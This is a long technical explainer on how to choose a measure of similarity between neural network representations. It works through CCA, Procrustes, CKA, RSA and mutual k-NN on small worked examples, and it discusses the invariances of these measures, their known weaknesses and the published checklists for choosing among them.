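# How to choose a measure of similarity between neural representations

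## What does a similarity measure compare, and which criteria have been proposed?

A representation similarity measure takes the activations of two neural networks on the same inputs and returns one number for how similar they are. A neural network passes each input through a series of layers made up of units, each of which outputs a number called its activation. The activations that a photograph or a sentence produces in one layer are that layer's representation of it. Researchers compare representations to learn whether two networks with the same design but different random starting weights end up alike, or which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another. They also compare image models with text models, and artificial networks with brain recordings.

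The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists more than thirty similarity measures. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024), which accompanies a software library of such measures, notes that the field has no clear guidelines for choosing one. The choice matters because two measures can give opposite results on the same data, even when the data are only four points in a plane.

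### Two matrices and no shared units

A similarity measure compares the activations of one layer from each of two networks given the same n inputs. The first network's activations form a matrix X with n rows and p columns, one row per input and one column per unit. The second network's form a matrix Y with n rows and q columns. Each matrix is a representation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) set up the problem this way in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*.

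Row 7 of X and row 7 of Y belong to the same input, but the columns of the two matrices don't correspond. The widths p and q usually differ, and even when they are equal, the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. Neuroscientists had met this difficulty earlier, when they tried to relate the units of a computer model to the channels of a brain scanner. Kriegeskorte and colleagues described it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) as a problem of defining the "correspondency" between the two.

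Subtracting one matrix from the other therefore doesn't give a useful measure of similarity. Suppose a layer has two units, and four inputs produce the representation X, with points (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). A second network has the representation Y, which is X with the second axis tripled: (2, 3), (2, −3), (−2, 3) and (−2, −3). The Frobenius norm of a matrix, written ‖A‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so ‖X − Y‖ is 4. If we swap the labels of X's two units, the distance from X to the relabelled copy is √40, about 6.3, which is larger than its distance to the second network's representation.

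The inputs that make up the rows also need to be chosen carefully. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) compared speech models with the measured acoustic layout of vowels in fifteen languages. The gap between trained speech and audio models and plain spectral features was 0.0545. Changing which vowel categories were included, while keeping their number fixed, moved that gap by 0.146 on average. Every measure below takes the inputs as given, so its mathematical properties cannot correct for a poor selection.

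Nearly all the calculations start with centring, which means subtracting each column's mean so that every unit averages zero over the n inputs. This turns X into HX, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. Centring removes constant offsets. Adding 5 to one unit's output for every input doesn't change how the network tells the inputs apart, but without centring it would change the inner products between their representations. The four points above already have zero means, and from here on X and Y stand for centred matrices.

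A centred representation gives rise to two tables. XᵀX has one entry for every pair of units, and dividing it by n − 1 gives the covariance matrix, which records how the units vary together. XXᵀ has one entry for every pair of inputs, the inner product of their two rows. This is the Gram matrix. It measures n by n whatever the width of the layer, so the Gram matrices of two networks line up entry by entry even though their units do not. A third product, XᵀY, holds the covariances between the units of one network and the units of the other, again up to the factor n − 1. One identity ties these together:

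tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖XᵀY‖²

The left side, where tr is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), is what you get by multiplying the two Gram matrices entry by entry and adding up the products. The right side is the sum of the squared entries of XᵀY. As Kornblith and colleagues point out, comparing the networks by their pairs of inputs is therefore the same calculation as comparing them by their pairs of units.

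The identity can be checked by hand for the four points. XᵀX is diagonal with entries 16 and 4, YᵀY is diagonal with entries 16 and 36, and XᵀY is diagonal with entries 16 and 12. The first row of the Gram matrix of X is 5, 3, −3, −5, and that of Y is 13, −5, 5, −13. Their products sum to 65 − 15 − 15 + 65 = 100. Each of the other three rows also sums to 100 in this way, so the left side of the identity is 400. The right side is 16² + 12², which is also 400.

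### Five measures on the same four points

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is the oldest and most forgiving of the five. It finds a weighted sum of the units of X and a weighted sum of the units of Y that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. That correlation is ρ₁. The next, ρ₂, comes from the best pair of weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier pair, and so on up to m, the smaller of the two widths. The usual summary is the mean:

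CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + … + ρₘ) / m

The ρ's are the singular values of (XᵀX)^(−1/2) XᵀY (YᵀY)^(−1/2). Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its principal directions, and the two outer terms rescale each representation so that all its directions have equal variance. The ρ's therefore measure how far the two sets of units contain the same information up to a linear recombination. For the four points, the singular values are 16/√(16 × 16) and 12/√(4 × 36). Both equal 1, and so does the mean canonical correlation, because each unit of Y is a multiple of a unit of X.

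Procrustes comparison permits less. It may rotate or reflect one representation to fit the other, but it may not stretch it. The Procrustes distance is what remains after the best fit:

d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗)

Here the minimum runs over all orthogonal matrices Q, that is, all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Dividing out the overall sizes of the two representations gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

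Procrustes similarity = ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

It measures how closely the two clouds of points coincide after they are rotated into alignment and scaled to the same overall size. As written, the minimum over Q requires layers of equal width. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, show that the nuclear norm formula also works for unequal widths, and has the same effect as padding the narrower representation with columns of zeros. In the example, the axes already agree, so no rotation reduces the distance. It stays at 4, and the similarity is (16 + 12)/(√20 × √52) = 28/32.25, or about 0.87.

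Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes as a dominant tool for comparing deep networks, leaves the units alone and works on the Gram matrices. If one reads each Gram matrix as a single long list of n² numbers, linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Thanks to the identity above, the units give the same result:

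CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Linear CKA measures whether inputs that have large inner products in one network also have large inner products in the other. The numerator is, up to a constant, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic designed to test whether two sets of variables are independent. Other versions of CKA replace the inner product with a different kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. For the four points, the numerator is 400 and the denominator is √272 × √1552, about 649.7, so linear CKA is about 0.62. This is lower than the Procrustes figure because squaring gives the dominant axes of each network even more influence on the score. The first axis holds 80% of the variance in X, while the second holds 69% in Y.

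Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came out of neuroscience, with Kriegeskorte and colleagues' paper of 2008. The analyst computes the distance between every pair of inputs within each network and then correlates the two lists of distances:

RSA(X, Y) = corr(d(xᵢ, xⱼ), d(yᵢ, yⱼ)) over all pairs i < j

RSA measures whether pairs of inputs that lie far apart in one network also lie far apart in the other. It is a family of measures, because its definition fixes neither the distance d nor the type of correlation. Among the four points, two pairs differ only on the second axis (Euclidean distance 2 in X, 6 in Y), two differ only on the first (4 in both), and two differ on both axes (4.47 in X, 7.21 in Y). The score for these distances is 0.5 with Spearman's correlation, which uses only their rank order, and 0.04 with Pearson's, which uses the distances themselves. If a paper reports "RSA"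 without stating the distance and the type of correlation, readers can't tell which measure it used.

Mutual k-NN drops distances altogether and keeps only neighbours. For each input i, let S(i) be the set of its k nearest neighbours in X, and T(i) the set of its k nearest neighbours in Y. Then

mutual k-NN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |S(i) ∩ T(i)| / k

which is the average share of neighbours in common. It tells how far the two networks agree on which inputs belong close together. With k = 1 the answer for the four points is 0. In X the nearest neighbour of (2, 1) is (2, −1), straight across the second axis. In Y the stretching has pushed that partner 6 units away, and the nearest neighbour is now the one across the first axis, at 4. The same swap happens at all four points. With k = 2, however, both sets contain the same two inputs and the score jumps to 1.

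For this one pair of representations, the mean canonical correlation is 1, Procrustes similarity is 0.87, linear CKA is 0.62, rank-based RSA is 0.5 and mutual 1-NN is 0. All five values are correct. CCA ignores the tripling, which a later layer that takes Y as input could undo by dividing one weight by three. But every input's nearest neighbor has changed, so mutual 1-NN is 0.

Part of the spread comes from differences in scale, since 0.62 on one measure need not mean less similarity than 0.87 on another. In Khaous and Wisniewski's speech data, the range from an untrained network to perfect recovery of the vowel layout was 0.50 points on RSA, but 0.33 and 0.17 points on the two other measures they used. If the measures differed only in scale, they would all rank pairs of networks in the same order.

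The measures can rank representations differently. Suppose a third network has the representation Z, a slightly lopsided version of X with the same four inputs at (2, 1.5), (2, −1.5), (−2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5). The mean canonical correlation between X and Z is 0.95, so CCA ranks Y closer to X than Z. Procrustes similarity is 0.98, linear CKA 0.98 and mutual 1-NN 1, and all three rank Z closer by a wide margin. Rankings can agree better on real networks than in this constructed example. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, scored 78 vision models with a range of measures and found most of the measures highly correlated in rank. When they compared vision models with language models, the strength of the alignment depended on the measure and on the task for which the vision model had been trained. Harvey and colleagues found a rather loose link between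 CKA and Procrustes similarity, and do not expect the two to be interchangeable in practice.

### Where the criteria came from

Choosing one of these measures requires a criterion that does not depend on liking the result. Nobody knows the true similarity of two networks in advance, so most of the proposed criteria are formal properties of the measures.

The longest-running dispute is over invariance. A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to a representation leaves the score unchanged. Early users of CCA on neural networks wanted invariance to every invertible linear map, such as the tripling of an axis in Y, because the next layer can undo any such map. Kornblith and colleagues thought this far too permissive. They argued for invariance only to rotations, reflections and isotropic scaling, which multiplies all activations by one positive number, and proposed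 linear CKA. Williams and colleagues, in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), also wanted the measure to yield a proper metric, a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, because methods for clustering networks often assume one.

Klabunde and colleagues compare measures on such criteria in a large table. For each measure, they record whether it is invariant to each of six groups of transformations, what preprocessing it needs, whether it can compare layers of unequal width, and whether it is a metric.

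*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) adds further criteria: a score should have a plain meaning, take a fixed value for unrelated representations, be robust to a few extreme data points, and remain feasible to compute on large datasets. The paper's triplet similarity index is the share of comparisons of the form "A is closer to B than to C" that hold in both networks or in neither. Its expected value for unrelated representations is one half, as long as ties are rare. For X and Y it is two thirds, because one of the three possible comparisons for each input flips.

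### Two short checklists

Two papers on how image and text models relate reduce the choice of similarity measure to tables with a few columns. The tables are useful summaries of what the writers considered, but they need to be read alongside the definitions.

Huh and colleagues argue that networks of all kinds are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main measure is mutual k-NN, which they adopted after finding only a weak trend with CKA. In an appendix, they compare eight measures on four properties. They call a measure symmetric if d(x, y) = d(y, x) "with respect to the data points", and global if the computation for each sample uses all samples. A measure is ordinal if it depends on the ordering of distances, and batchable if one can compute it in a reasonable time.

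| Measure | Symmetric | Global | Ordinal | Batchable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Unbiased CKA | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mutual k-NN | yes | no | no | yes |
| CKNNA | yes | at full k | yes | yes |
| Cycle k-NN | no | no | no | yes |
| Edit k-NN | yes | at full k | yes | no |
| LCS k-NN | yes | at full k | yes | no |

Several of these are variants of measures already defined. Unbiased CKA corrects the HSIC estimate for finite-sample bias. SVCCA applies CCA after reducing each representation to its leading principal components, commonly enough to cover 99% of the variance. CKNNA is CKA restricted to pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both networks. Cycle k-NN checks whether an input's nearest neighbour in one network has that same input as its nearest neighbour in the other. The last two compare ordered lists of neighbours,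 either by the number of edits needed to turn one list into the other or by their longest common subsequence.

"At full k" stands for an asterisk in the original, which marks measures that become global and remain meaningful when k grows to include all the inputs. Mutual k-NN does not remain meaningful, because once every other input counts as a neighbour, any two networks have identical neighbour sets and the score is always 1. At the same setting, CKNNA becomes CKA, apart from the terms that pair an input with itself.

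In the ordinal column, Huh and colleagues use "ordinal" to mean only that a measure takes order into account. CKA qualifies because it distinguishes the neighbour lists {a, b, c} and {c, a, b}, which mutual k-NN treats as the same. In statistics, an ordinal method usually depends only on order, as Spearman's correlation does, and Soares and colleagues use the word that way. CKA is not ordinal in this sense, since it uses the actual sizes of inner products.

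Their table and formula also differ on mutual k-NN. The table describes it as intersection over union, but the formula divides the overlap by k. If two networks share five of ten neighbours, the formula gives 0.5, while intersection over union gives 5/15, or about 0.33. Klabunde and colleagues list the intersection-over-union version as a separate measure, k-NN Jaccard similarity. The standardising library of 2024 is meant to resolve such confusions by mapping existing variants of CKA and other measures onto one system of names.

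A more serious weakness of the table as a guide to choosing is that it doesn't distinguish CKA from SVCCA. Both have a yes in every column, yet they give different values on the four points. SVCCA needs both axes to reach 99% of the variance there, so it coincides with CCA and gives 1, while CKA gives 0.62. The table also omits RSA and Procrustes distance.

Yoon, Yue and Kim (2025), in *Escaping Plato's Cave*, drew up the other checklist to explain why they chose four measures to test whether separately trained vision and language models agree on images and captions. All four are unsupervised, meaning they use no labels, and all use second-order statistics such as inner products or covariances. Yoon and colleagues say that using these statistics makes the measures scale-invariant and comparable across modalities. They then sort the measures as follows.

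| Measure | Symmetric | Data-driven or canonical | Global or local | Batchable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | yes | data-driven | global | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | data-driven | global | yes |
| CKA | yes | canonical | global | yes |
| CKNNA | yes | canonical | local | yes |

A data-driven measure learns projections that bring the two representations together before it scores them, so its score is the best agreement such projections can reach. A canonical measure scores the representations as they stand. Canonical correlation analysis is therefore data-driven, despite its name. Global measures add up all pairs of inputs, while local measures count only mutual near neighbours. Yoon and colleagues classify CKNNA as local, whereas Huh and colleagues also count it as global, with a qualification. They differ because they have different values of k, the number of neighbours, in mind. Yoon and colleagues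 keep the earlier definitions of symmetry and batchability almost word for word.

All four measures are marked as symmetric and batchable, so those two properties cannot help anyone choose among them. Neither can the three properties that Yoon and colleagues assign to the whole group. These shared properties can at most justify leaving out other measures, such as cycle k-NN, which is not symmetric, or the edit-based one, which is slow. Only the two middle columns distinguish among the four, and CCA and SVCCA have the same entries in both. Yet when Yoon and colleagues scored matching images and captions with the language model Gemma2 and the vision model DINOv2, CCA gave 0.94 and SVCCA gave 0.43. For CCA they kept 50 dimensions and reported the largest canonical correlation, while for SVCCA they kept 10 and reported the mean.

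## What do second-order statistics capture, and what do they miss?

Yoon and colleagues describe CCA, SVCCA, CKA and CKNNA as measures that use second-order statistics. The term "second-order" has two meanings in this field. In statistics, it refers to second moments, which are averages of products of two activations, such as variances and covariances. Means are first-order, and averages of products of three or more activations are higher-order.

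In psychology and neuroscience, "second-order" refers to a comparison of relations among inputs. A first-order comparison directly compares two networks' activations for the same photograph of a dog. In a second-order comparison, the researcher measures how far the dog is from a cat within each network and compares the two distances. RSA works this way. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, traces RSA's roots to a 1970 paper on "second-order isomorphism" by the psychologists Shepard and Chipman.

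A measure can be second-order in one sense but not the other. RSA with Spearman's correlation compares relations among inputs, but its score can't be computed from covariances alone. CCA needs only covariances, but in its usual form it matches directions in the two networks rather than pairs of inputs. Linear CKA is second-order in both senses, because its numerator can be computed from either XᵀY or the two Gram matrices, by the identity in the previous section. Researchers can therefore use whichever matrices are smaller. For 10,000 inputs and two layers of 512 units, XᵀY has about 260,000 entries, while each Gram matrix has 100 million.

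### Which measures depend only on covariances

Nearly every measure in use can be computed from inner products between inputs, so knowing that a measure uses them tells us little. For example, the squared distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, where K is the Gram matrix, so K also determines each input's nearest neighbours. A stricter test is whether any two datasets with the same covariances within and between the two representations must get the same score.

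CCA, linear CKA and Procrustes similarity pass this test. SVCCA also passes, because it picks its leading principal components from the covariances and then applies CCA. CKNNA fails because it adds up products only over pairs of near neighbours, and you can't tell from covariances which inputs are neighbours. CKA also fails with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores two inputs by a bell-shaped function of the distance between them.

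Yoon and colleagues' description is therefore right for the linear versions of three of their four measures. They also used an RBF kernel for CKA and in a nonlinear form of principal component analysis that they ran before CCA. The choice hardly mattered for CCA, where the linear and nonlinear versions never differed by more than 0.01.

### High-variance directions dominate linear CKA

Principal component analysis splits a centred representation into uncorrelated directions. Let λᵢ be the sum of the squared positions of the inputs along the i-th direction of X, and let uᵢ be the list of those n positions, scaled to unit length. The same quantities for Y are μⱼ and vⱼ. The Gram matrices are then

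XXᵀ = Σᵢ λᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ and YYᵀ = Σⱼ μⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ

If we multiply the two and take the trace, each pair of directions contributes λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)². The norm of each Gram matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues, so

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) √(Σⱼ μⱼ²))

Kornblith and colleagues compare this with the mean squared canonical correlation, Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / m. Both formulas contain the same overlaps between directions, but CCA counts them equally, while CKA weights each one by the product of the two directions' eigenvalues. For the four points of the previous section, the overlap is 1 between matching axes and 0 otherwise, so the numerator of CKA is 16 × 16 + 4 × 36 = 400, as before.

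Linear CKA multiplies the eigenvalues of the two representations, so a direction's influence grows roughly with the square of its variance. Suppose two representations share one direction with eigenvalue 100, and each has fifty more directions with eigenvalue 1 that are unrelated to anything in the other. A third of the variance in each representation is unshared, but linear CKA is 10,000/10,050, or 0.995, while the mean squared canonical correlation is 1/51, or 0.02. If instead the fifty small directions match and the large one does not, CKA falls to 0.005 and the mean squared canonical correlation rises to 0.98.

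Kornblith and colleagues defend giving large principal components more weight because networks trained from different starting weights develop similar ones, and because distances between inputs, which depend mainly on those components, have proved useful in other tasks. But a large component need not matter to the network, and it can be pure noise. The 2025 paper *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* starts with two representations that are identical up to a rotation and adds strong random activity to one of them across many units. Linear CKA then falls to at most about √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions in the original representation and P is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that limit is about 0.1, even though the noisy representation still contains everything in the other one.

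### Changing the score while the network still works

A few unusual inputs can create a dominant direction too. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied this case by copying a representation and moving some of its inputs a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the copy acquires one direction with a huge eigenvalue, and positions along it record only whether an input moved. All the other directions drop out of the score. If s is the share of inputs that stay in place, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

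(s / (1 − s)) × (‖mean of the unmoved inputs‖² / mean of ‖x‖² over all inputs) × √D

Here D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which estimates how many dimensions a representation effectively uses. It equals 1 when one direction holds all the variance and the number of directions when they all have the same variance.

If just one input of average size moves far away, the limit becomes √D/(n − 1). For n = 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension of D = 100, that is about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 inputs have not moved relative to one another. The shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of movement.

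Davari and colleagues tested this on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small labelled photographs. They took the last hidden layer's representation of 10,000 images and moved a whole class away from the others, in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered representations quickly fell to nearly 0, even though the same linear classifier could still label both with more than 90% accuracy. Moving a single image also lowered CKA, but only when the image was moved much farther.

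They then trained the network to change its own CKA scores. The training objective rewarded it for reproducing its original outputs and for matching a chosen table of CKA values between its layers. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%. A version trained to have high CKA between all its layers reached 85.5%, and one trained to have low CKA between them reached 85.4%. Other versions, trained so that their tables of scores formed a picture of a Christmas tree or a carrot, had accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. A plot of the last hidden layer of the high-CKA version showed that training had moved part of one class far from everything else. This is the method used in the theorem, although the training objective did not specify it.

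High scores can also mislead. Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA between the early layers of three networks: one trained normally, one trained to memorise random labels, and one left untrained. Yet the filters these layers apply to images looked very different.

In these experiments, moving a class changes the distances between inputs, and linear CKA correctly reflects that change. The mistake is to infer what the network does from the CKA score. Most of the examples are deliberately constructed, and Davari and colleagues say that some of the harmful transformations may not arise in many applications. But they also cite work by Nguyen and colleagues on ordinary large networks, where a few dominant images had produced the high CKA between later layers that researchers had attributed to the architecture.

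### What the scores imply about decodable information

There is still a link between these scores and function, provided that "function" means what a linear readout can extract. A linear readout is a weighted sum of a layer's units, fitted to predict some target value for each input. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, choose the weights w for a target z by maximising

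(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀG(X)w

Suppose we fit a readout for the same target to each network, using an objective with two terms. The first term rewards agreement with the target, and the second penalises the weights in a way set by a matrix G. We then take the inner product of the two networks' predictions and average it over random targets. If G is a multiple of the identity matrix, the second term penalises large weights, and the normalised average equals linear CKA. If G is the covariance matrix, the term penalises only large outputs, and the normalised average equals the mean squared canonical correlation.

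CKA therefore differs from CCA in penalizing the size of readout weights themselves. A readout needs large weights to recover information from a low-variance direction, so under CKA it recovers that information only faintly. In the four-point example, with the same weight penalty for both networks, the readout from X reproduces a target that follows the first axis four times as strongly as one that follows the second. The readout from Y reproduces the second target 2.25 times as strongly as the first. Linear CKA is the cosine between these two profiles, (4, 1) and (4, 9), which again gives 0.62.

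Harvey and colleagues obtain these results by averaging over targets whose values are uncorrelated from one input to the next. In real tasks, the values are usually correlated; two photographs of dogs, for example, usually need the same label. Two networks can agree on average across targets but disagree on the one being studied, so for a known task it makes more sense to compare the readouts for that task directly. The theory also covers only linear regression, so it leaves out anything that a later layer could extract nonlinearly.

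Procrustes distance gives a stronger guarantee. Harvey and colleagues prove that if the Procrustes distance between two suitably normalised representations is small, the average difference between their readouts must also be small. The reverse holds only if the difference between the two normalised Gram matrices has a low participation ratio, meaning that it is concentrated in a few dimensions. Otherwise, the Procrustes distance can be large even when the readouts agree well on average.

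### A dependence that covariance cannot detect

Suppose one network has a single unit with activations x = −1, 0 and 1 on three inputs, and another has a single unit with activations y = x², or 1, 0 and 1. The first network's activations completely determine the second's. But after centring, y is (1/3, −2/3, 1/3), and its inner product with x is −1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0. Linear CKA, canonical correlation and Procrustes similarity all depend on the covariance between x and y, so all three are 0. Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, makes the same point about principal component analysis, using data whose variables are related but appear unrelated in the covariance matrix.

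CKA with an RBF kernel can pick up this kind of dependence. The kernel is

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly the similarity between two inputs fades with distance. The exponential contains every power of the squared distance, so the score responds to moments of every order. With σ = 1, RBF CKA between x and x² is 0.26.

A comparison with independent data shows that the nonzero RBF CKA does not come from the covariances. Repeating each of the three inputs three times gives a dataset of nine inputs and leaves all the scores unchanged. In a second dataset of nine inputs, each value of x occurs with y = 1, 1 and 0, so x and y are independent. The two datasets have the same variances and covariance, and linear CKA is 0 for both, but RBF CKA is 0.26 for the first and 0 for the second. More generally, Kornblith and colleagues note that for universal kernels,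 which include the RBF kernel, an HSIC of zero implies independence. With a linear kernel, it implies only that the covariances are zero.

The drawback is that someone has to choose σ. In the same example, RBF CKA is 0.01 at σ = 5 and 0.71 at σ = 0.2. The high value at σ = 0.2 is mostly an artefact. As σ shrinks, each input becomes similar only to itself, and every kernel matrix approaches the identity matrix. The score then approaches 1 for any two representations, however unrelated, as long as neither maps two inputs to the same point.

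With a wide kernel, RBF CKA is nearly the same as linear CKA. Alvarez proved in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit* that the two converge as the bandwidth σ grows. When distances are short relative to σ, the exponential is almost linear in the squared distance, and centring turns squared distances into inner products. If we measure σ in units of the median distance between inputs, the gap between them shrinks as (ρ/σ)², where ρ is the largest distance divided by the median. A single outlier raises ρ, so a bandwidth that makes RBF CKA effectively linear for one dataset may not do so for another.

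Most researchers set the RBF kernel's width, σ, to a fraction of the median distance. Kornblith and colleagues tested several fractions on ten networks with the same design and different starting weights. They measured how often a layer's most similar layer in another network was the corresponding one. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time. RBF CKA was equally accurate with σ at 0.8 of the median distance, but its accuracy was 99.1% at 0.4 and 80.6% at 0.2. A narrow kernel also needs more data. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), scores at the 0.2 setting took 30,000 images to stabilise, compared with 10,000 for linear CKA.

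An RBF kernel also fails to remove the weakness that Davari and colleagues found. They generated two clusters of points and moved one away. With the kernel bandwidth set to the median distance or half of it, RBF CKA soon fell below 0.2, just as linear CKA did. Only the bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance left CKA unaffected, and it did worst at matching layers.

One could go further and compare representations by information alone. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls two representations similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input. By this definition, x and x² are not similar, because x² loses the sign of x. But any invertible transformation of x is perfectly similar to x, however much it rearranges the inputs. Kornblith and colleagues had rejected mutual information for a related reason. In a network whose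 layers are all invertible, every pair of layers shares all the information in the input, so mutual information cannot distinguish between layers.

### RSA becomes CKA after centring

Centring squared distances also explains how RSA relates to CKA. The two methods usually give different numbers, but Williams shows that this is not because RSA uses distances and CKA uses inner products. Centring the table of squared distances means subtracting the mean of each row and each column and adding back the overall mean. This removes Kᵢᵢ and Kⱼⱼ from the formula for squared distance given earlier, because Kᵢᵢ is constant along its row and Kⱼⱼ along its column, and leaves −2 times the centred Gram matrix. The cosine between two tables centred this way is therefore exactly linear CKA.

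For the four points, the cosine between the two tables of squared distances is 0.85 before centring and 0.62 after it. Pearson's correlation, which is 0.18 here, does not replace this step, because it subtracts one overall mean rather than the mean of each row and column. For x and x², the uncentred cosine is 1/3, although linear CKA is 0. Williams notes that three points in a plane cannot score below 1/3 without centring, so a positive uncentred RSA score may not reflect any similarity.

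The result extends to kernels, so RBF CKA is the same as centred RSA with the distance 2 − 2k(xᵢ, xⱼ), which levels off for inputs that are far apart. It doesn't extend to RSA with Spearman's correlation, which Williams leaves out because rank-based versions are hard to analyse. Where the result applies, RSA and CKA are the same measure, so a study that reports both shouldn't count them as independent support for a conclusion.

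### Distances along a curved surface

Even a well-chosen kernel starts from straight-line distances between activations. If a network's inputs vary along a smooth surface, those distances can hide the surface's intrinsic geometry, meaning the distances measured along it. Rolling up a flat sheet leaves distances along the sheet unchanged, but CKA and Procrustes distance rate the flat and rolled sheets as very different. *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) proposes metric similarity analysis, which uses Riemannian geometry to compare distances within the surface.

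One method compares how far a layer's activations move in each of two networks when the input changes slightly. If J is the matrix of partial derivatives of the activations with respect to the input, then JᵀJ gives the squared length of that movement for each small step. At each input, the researcher finds the smallest and largest ratios of the two networks' squared lengths over all small steps, divides the smallest by the largest, and takes the square root. The similarity is the average of this value over the inputs. If a network triples one axis of a plane and leaves the other alone, the ratios are 9 and 1, and its similarity to a network that leaves the plane unchanged is 1/3.

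Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino tested metric similarity analysis on small networks that sorted points in a square into classes. Some started with small weights and learned new features, while others started with large weights and stayed close to their random initial state. The two kinds scored as almost identical under Procrustes comparison, but under metric similarity analysis they were much less alike than networks of the same kind with different random seeds. The feature-learning networks had stretched the surface near the class boundaries and gathered the points around the class centres.

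The method requires the function that the network computes, not just a matrix of activations, because one must take derivatives. It also requires a good description of the surface on which the inputs lie. Nobody has such a description for photographs, so Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino suggest studying low-dimensional slices instead. For brain recordings, researchers would first have to fit a model to densely sampled data, whereas RSA and CKA work well with sparse samples. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses Riemannian geometry only to check its main results, by repeating its comparison of models with a locally estimated metric.

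## Which changes to a representation, such as rescaling, should a measure ignore?

Every similarity measure ignores some differences between matrices. Swapping two columns of X changes the matrix, but the order of a layer's units is arbitrary, so the score should stay the same. Whether the score should change when one column is tripled depends on the question being asked. In the four-point example, tripling one column left the mean canonical correlation at 1 but lowered linear CKA to 0.62.

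In Klabunde and colleagues' formulation, a researcher first decides which transformations turn a representation into an equivalent one, then chooses a measure s that is invariant to exactly those transformations. This means that s(X, Y) = s(φ(X), ψ(Y)) for any permitted φ and ψ, even if φ and ψ differ. A measure with too few invariances picks up differences that don't matter, while one with too many misses some that do, no matter how much data is used.

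### Six groups of transformations

The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists six main groups of changes. In the table, P reorders columns, Q is orthogonal, A is any invertible matrix, a is a positive number and b contains one constant per unit. Angles between inputs are measured at the origin.

| Group | X becomes | Distances between inputs | Angles between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | XP | unchanged | unchanged |
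| Orthogonal | XQ | unchanged | unchanged |
| Isotropic scaling | aX | all multiplied by a | unchanged |
| Invertible linear | XA | changed | changed |
| Translation | X + 1bᵀ | unchanged | changed |
| Affine | XA + 1bᵀ | changed | changed |

Permutations are orthogonal maps, orthogonal maps and isotropic scalings are invertible linear maps, and invertible linear maps and translations are affine maps. A measure that ignores one of these groups therefore ignores every group inside it. Isotropic scaling is not orthogonal, because doubling all activations doubles all distances, and orthogonal maps preserve distances. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) mistakenly lists it among the orthogonal transformations, which would lead a reader to expect any rotation-invariant measure to ignore scale too.

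The next table shows which measures ignore which changes. It mostly follows Klabunde and colleagues, but their six groups don't include rescaling each unit by its own positive factor. A measure with a yes in both of the last two columns ignores all affine maps.

| Measure | Reordering units | Rotation | Isotropic scaling | Rescaling each unit | Any invertible linear map | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
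| Mean CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| PWCCA | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Linear HSIC | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Procrustes distance, raw data | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| RSA, Euclidean and Spearman | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Mutual k-NN, cosine | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
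| Soft matching distance | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |

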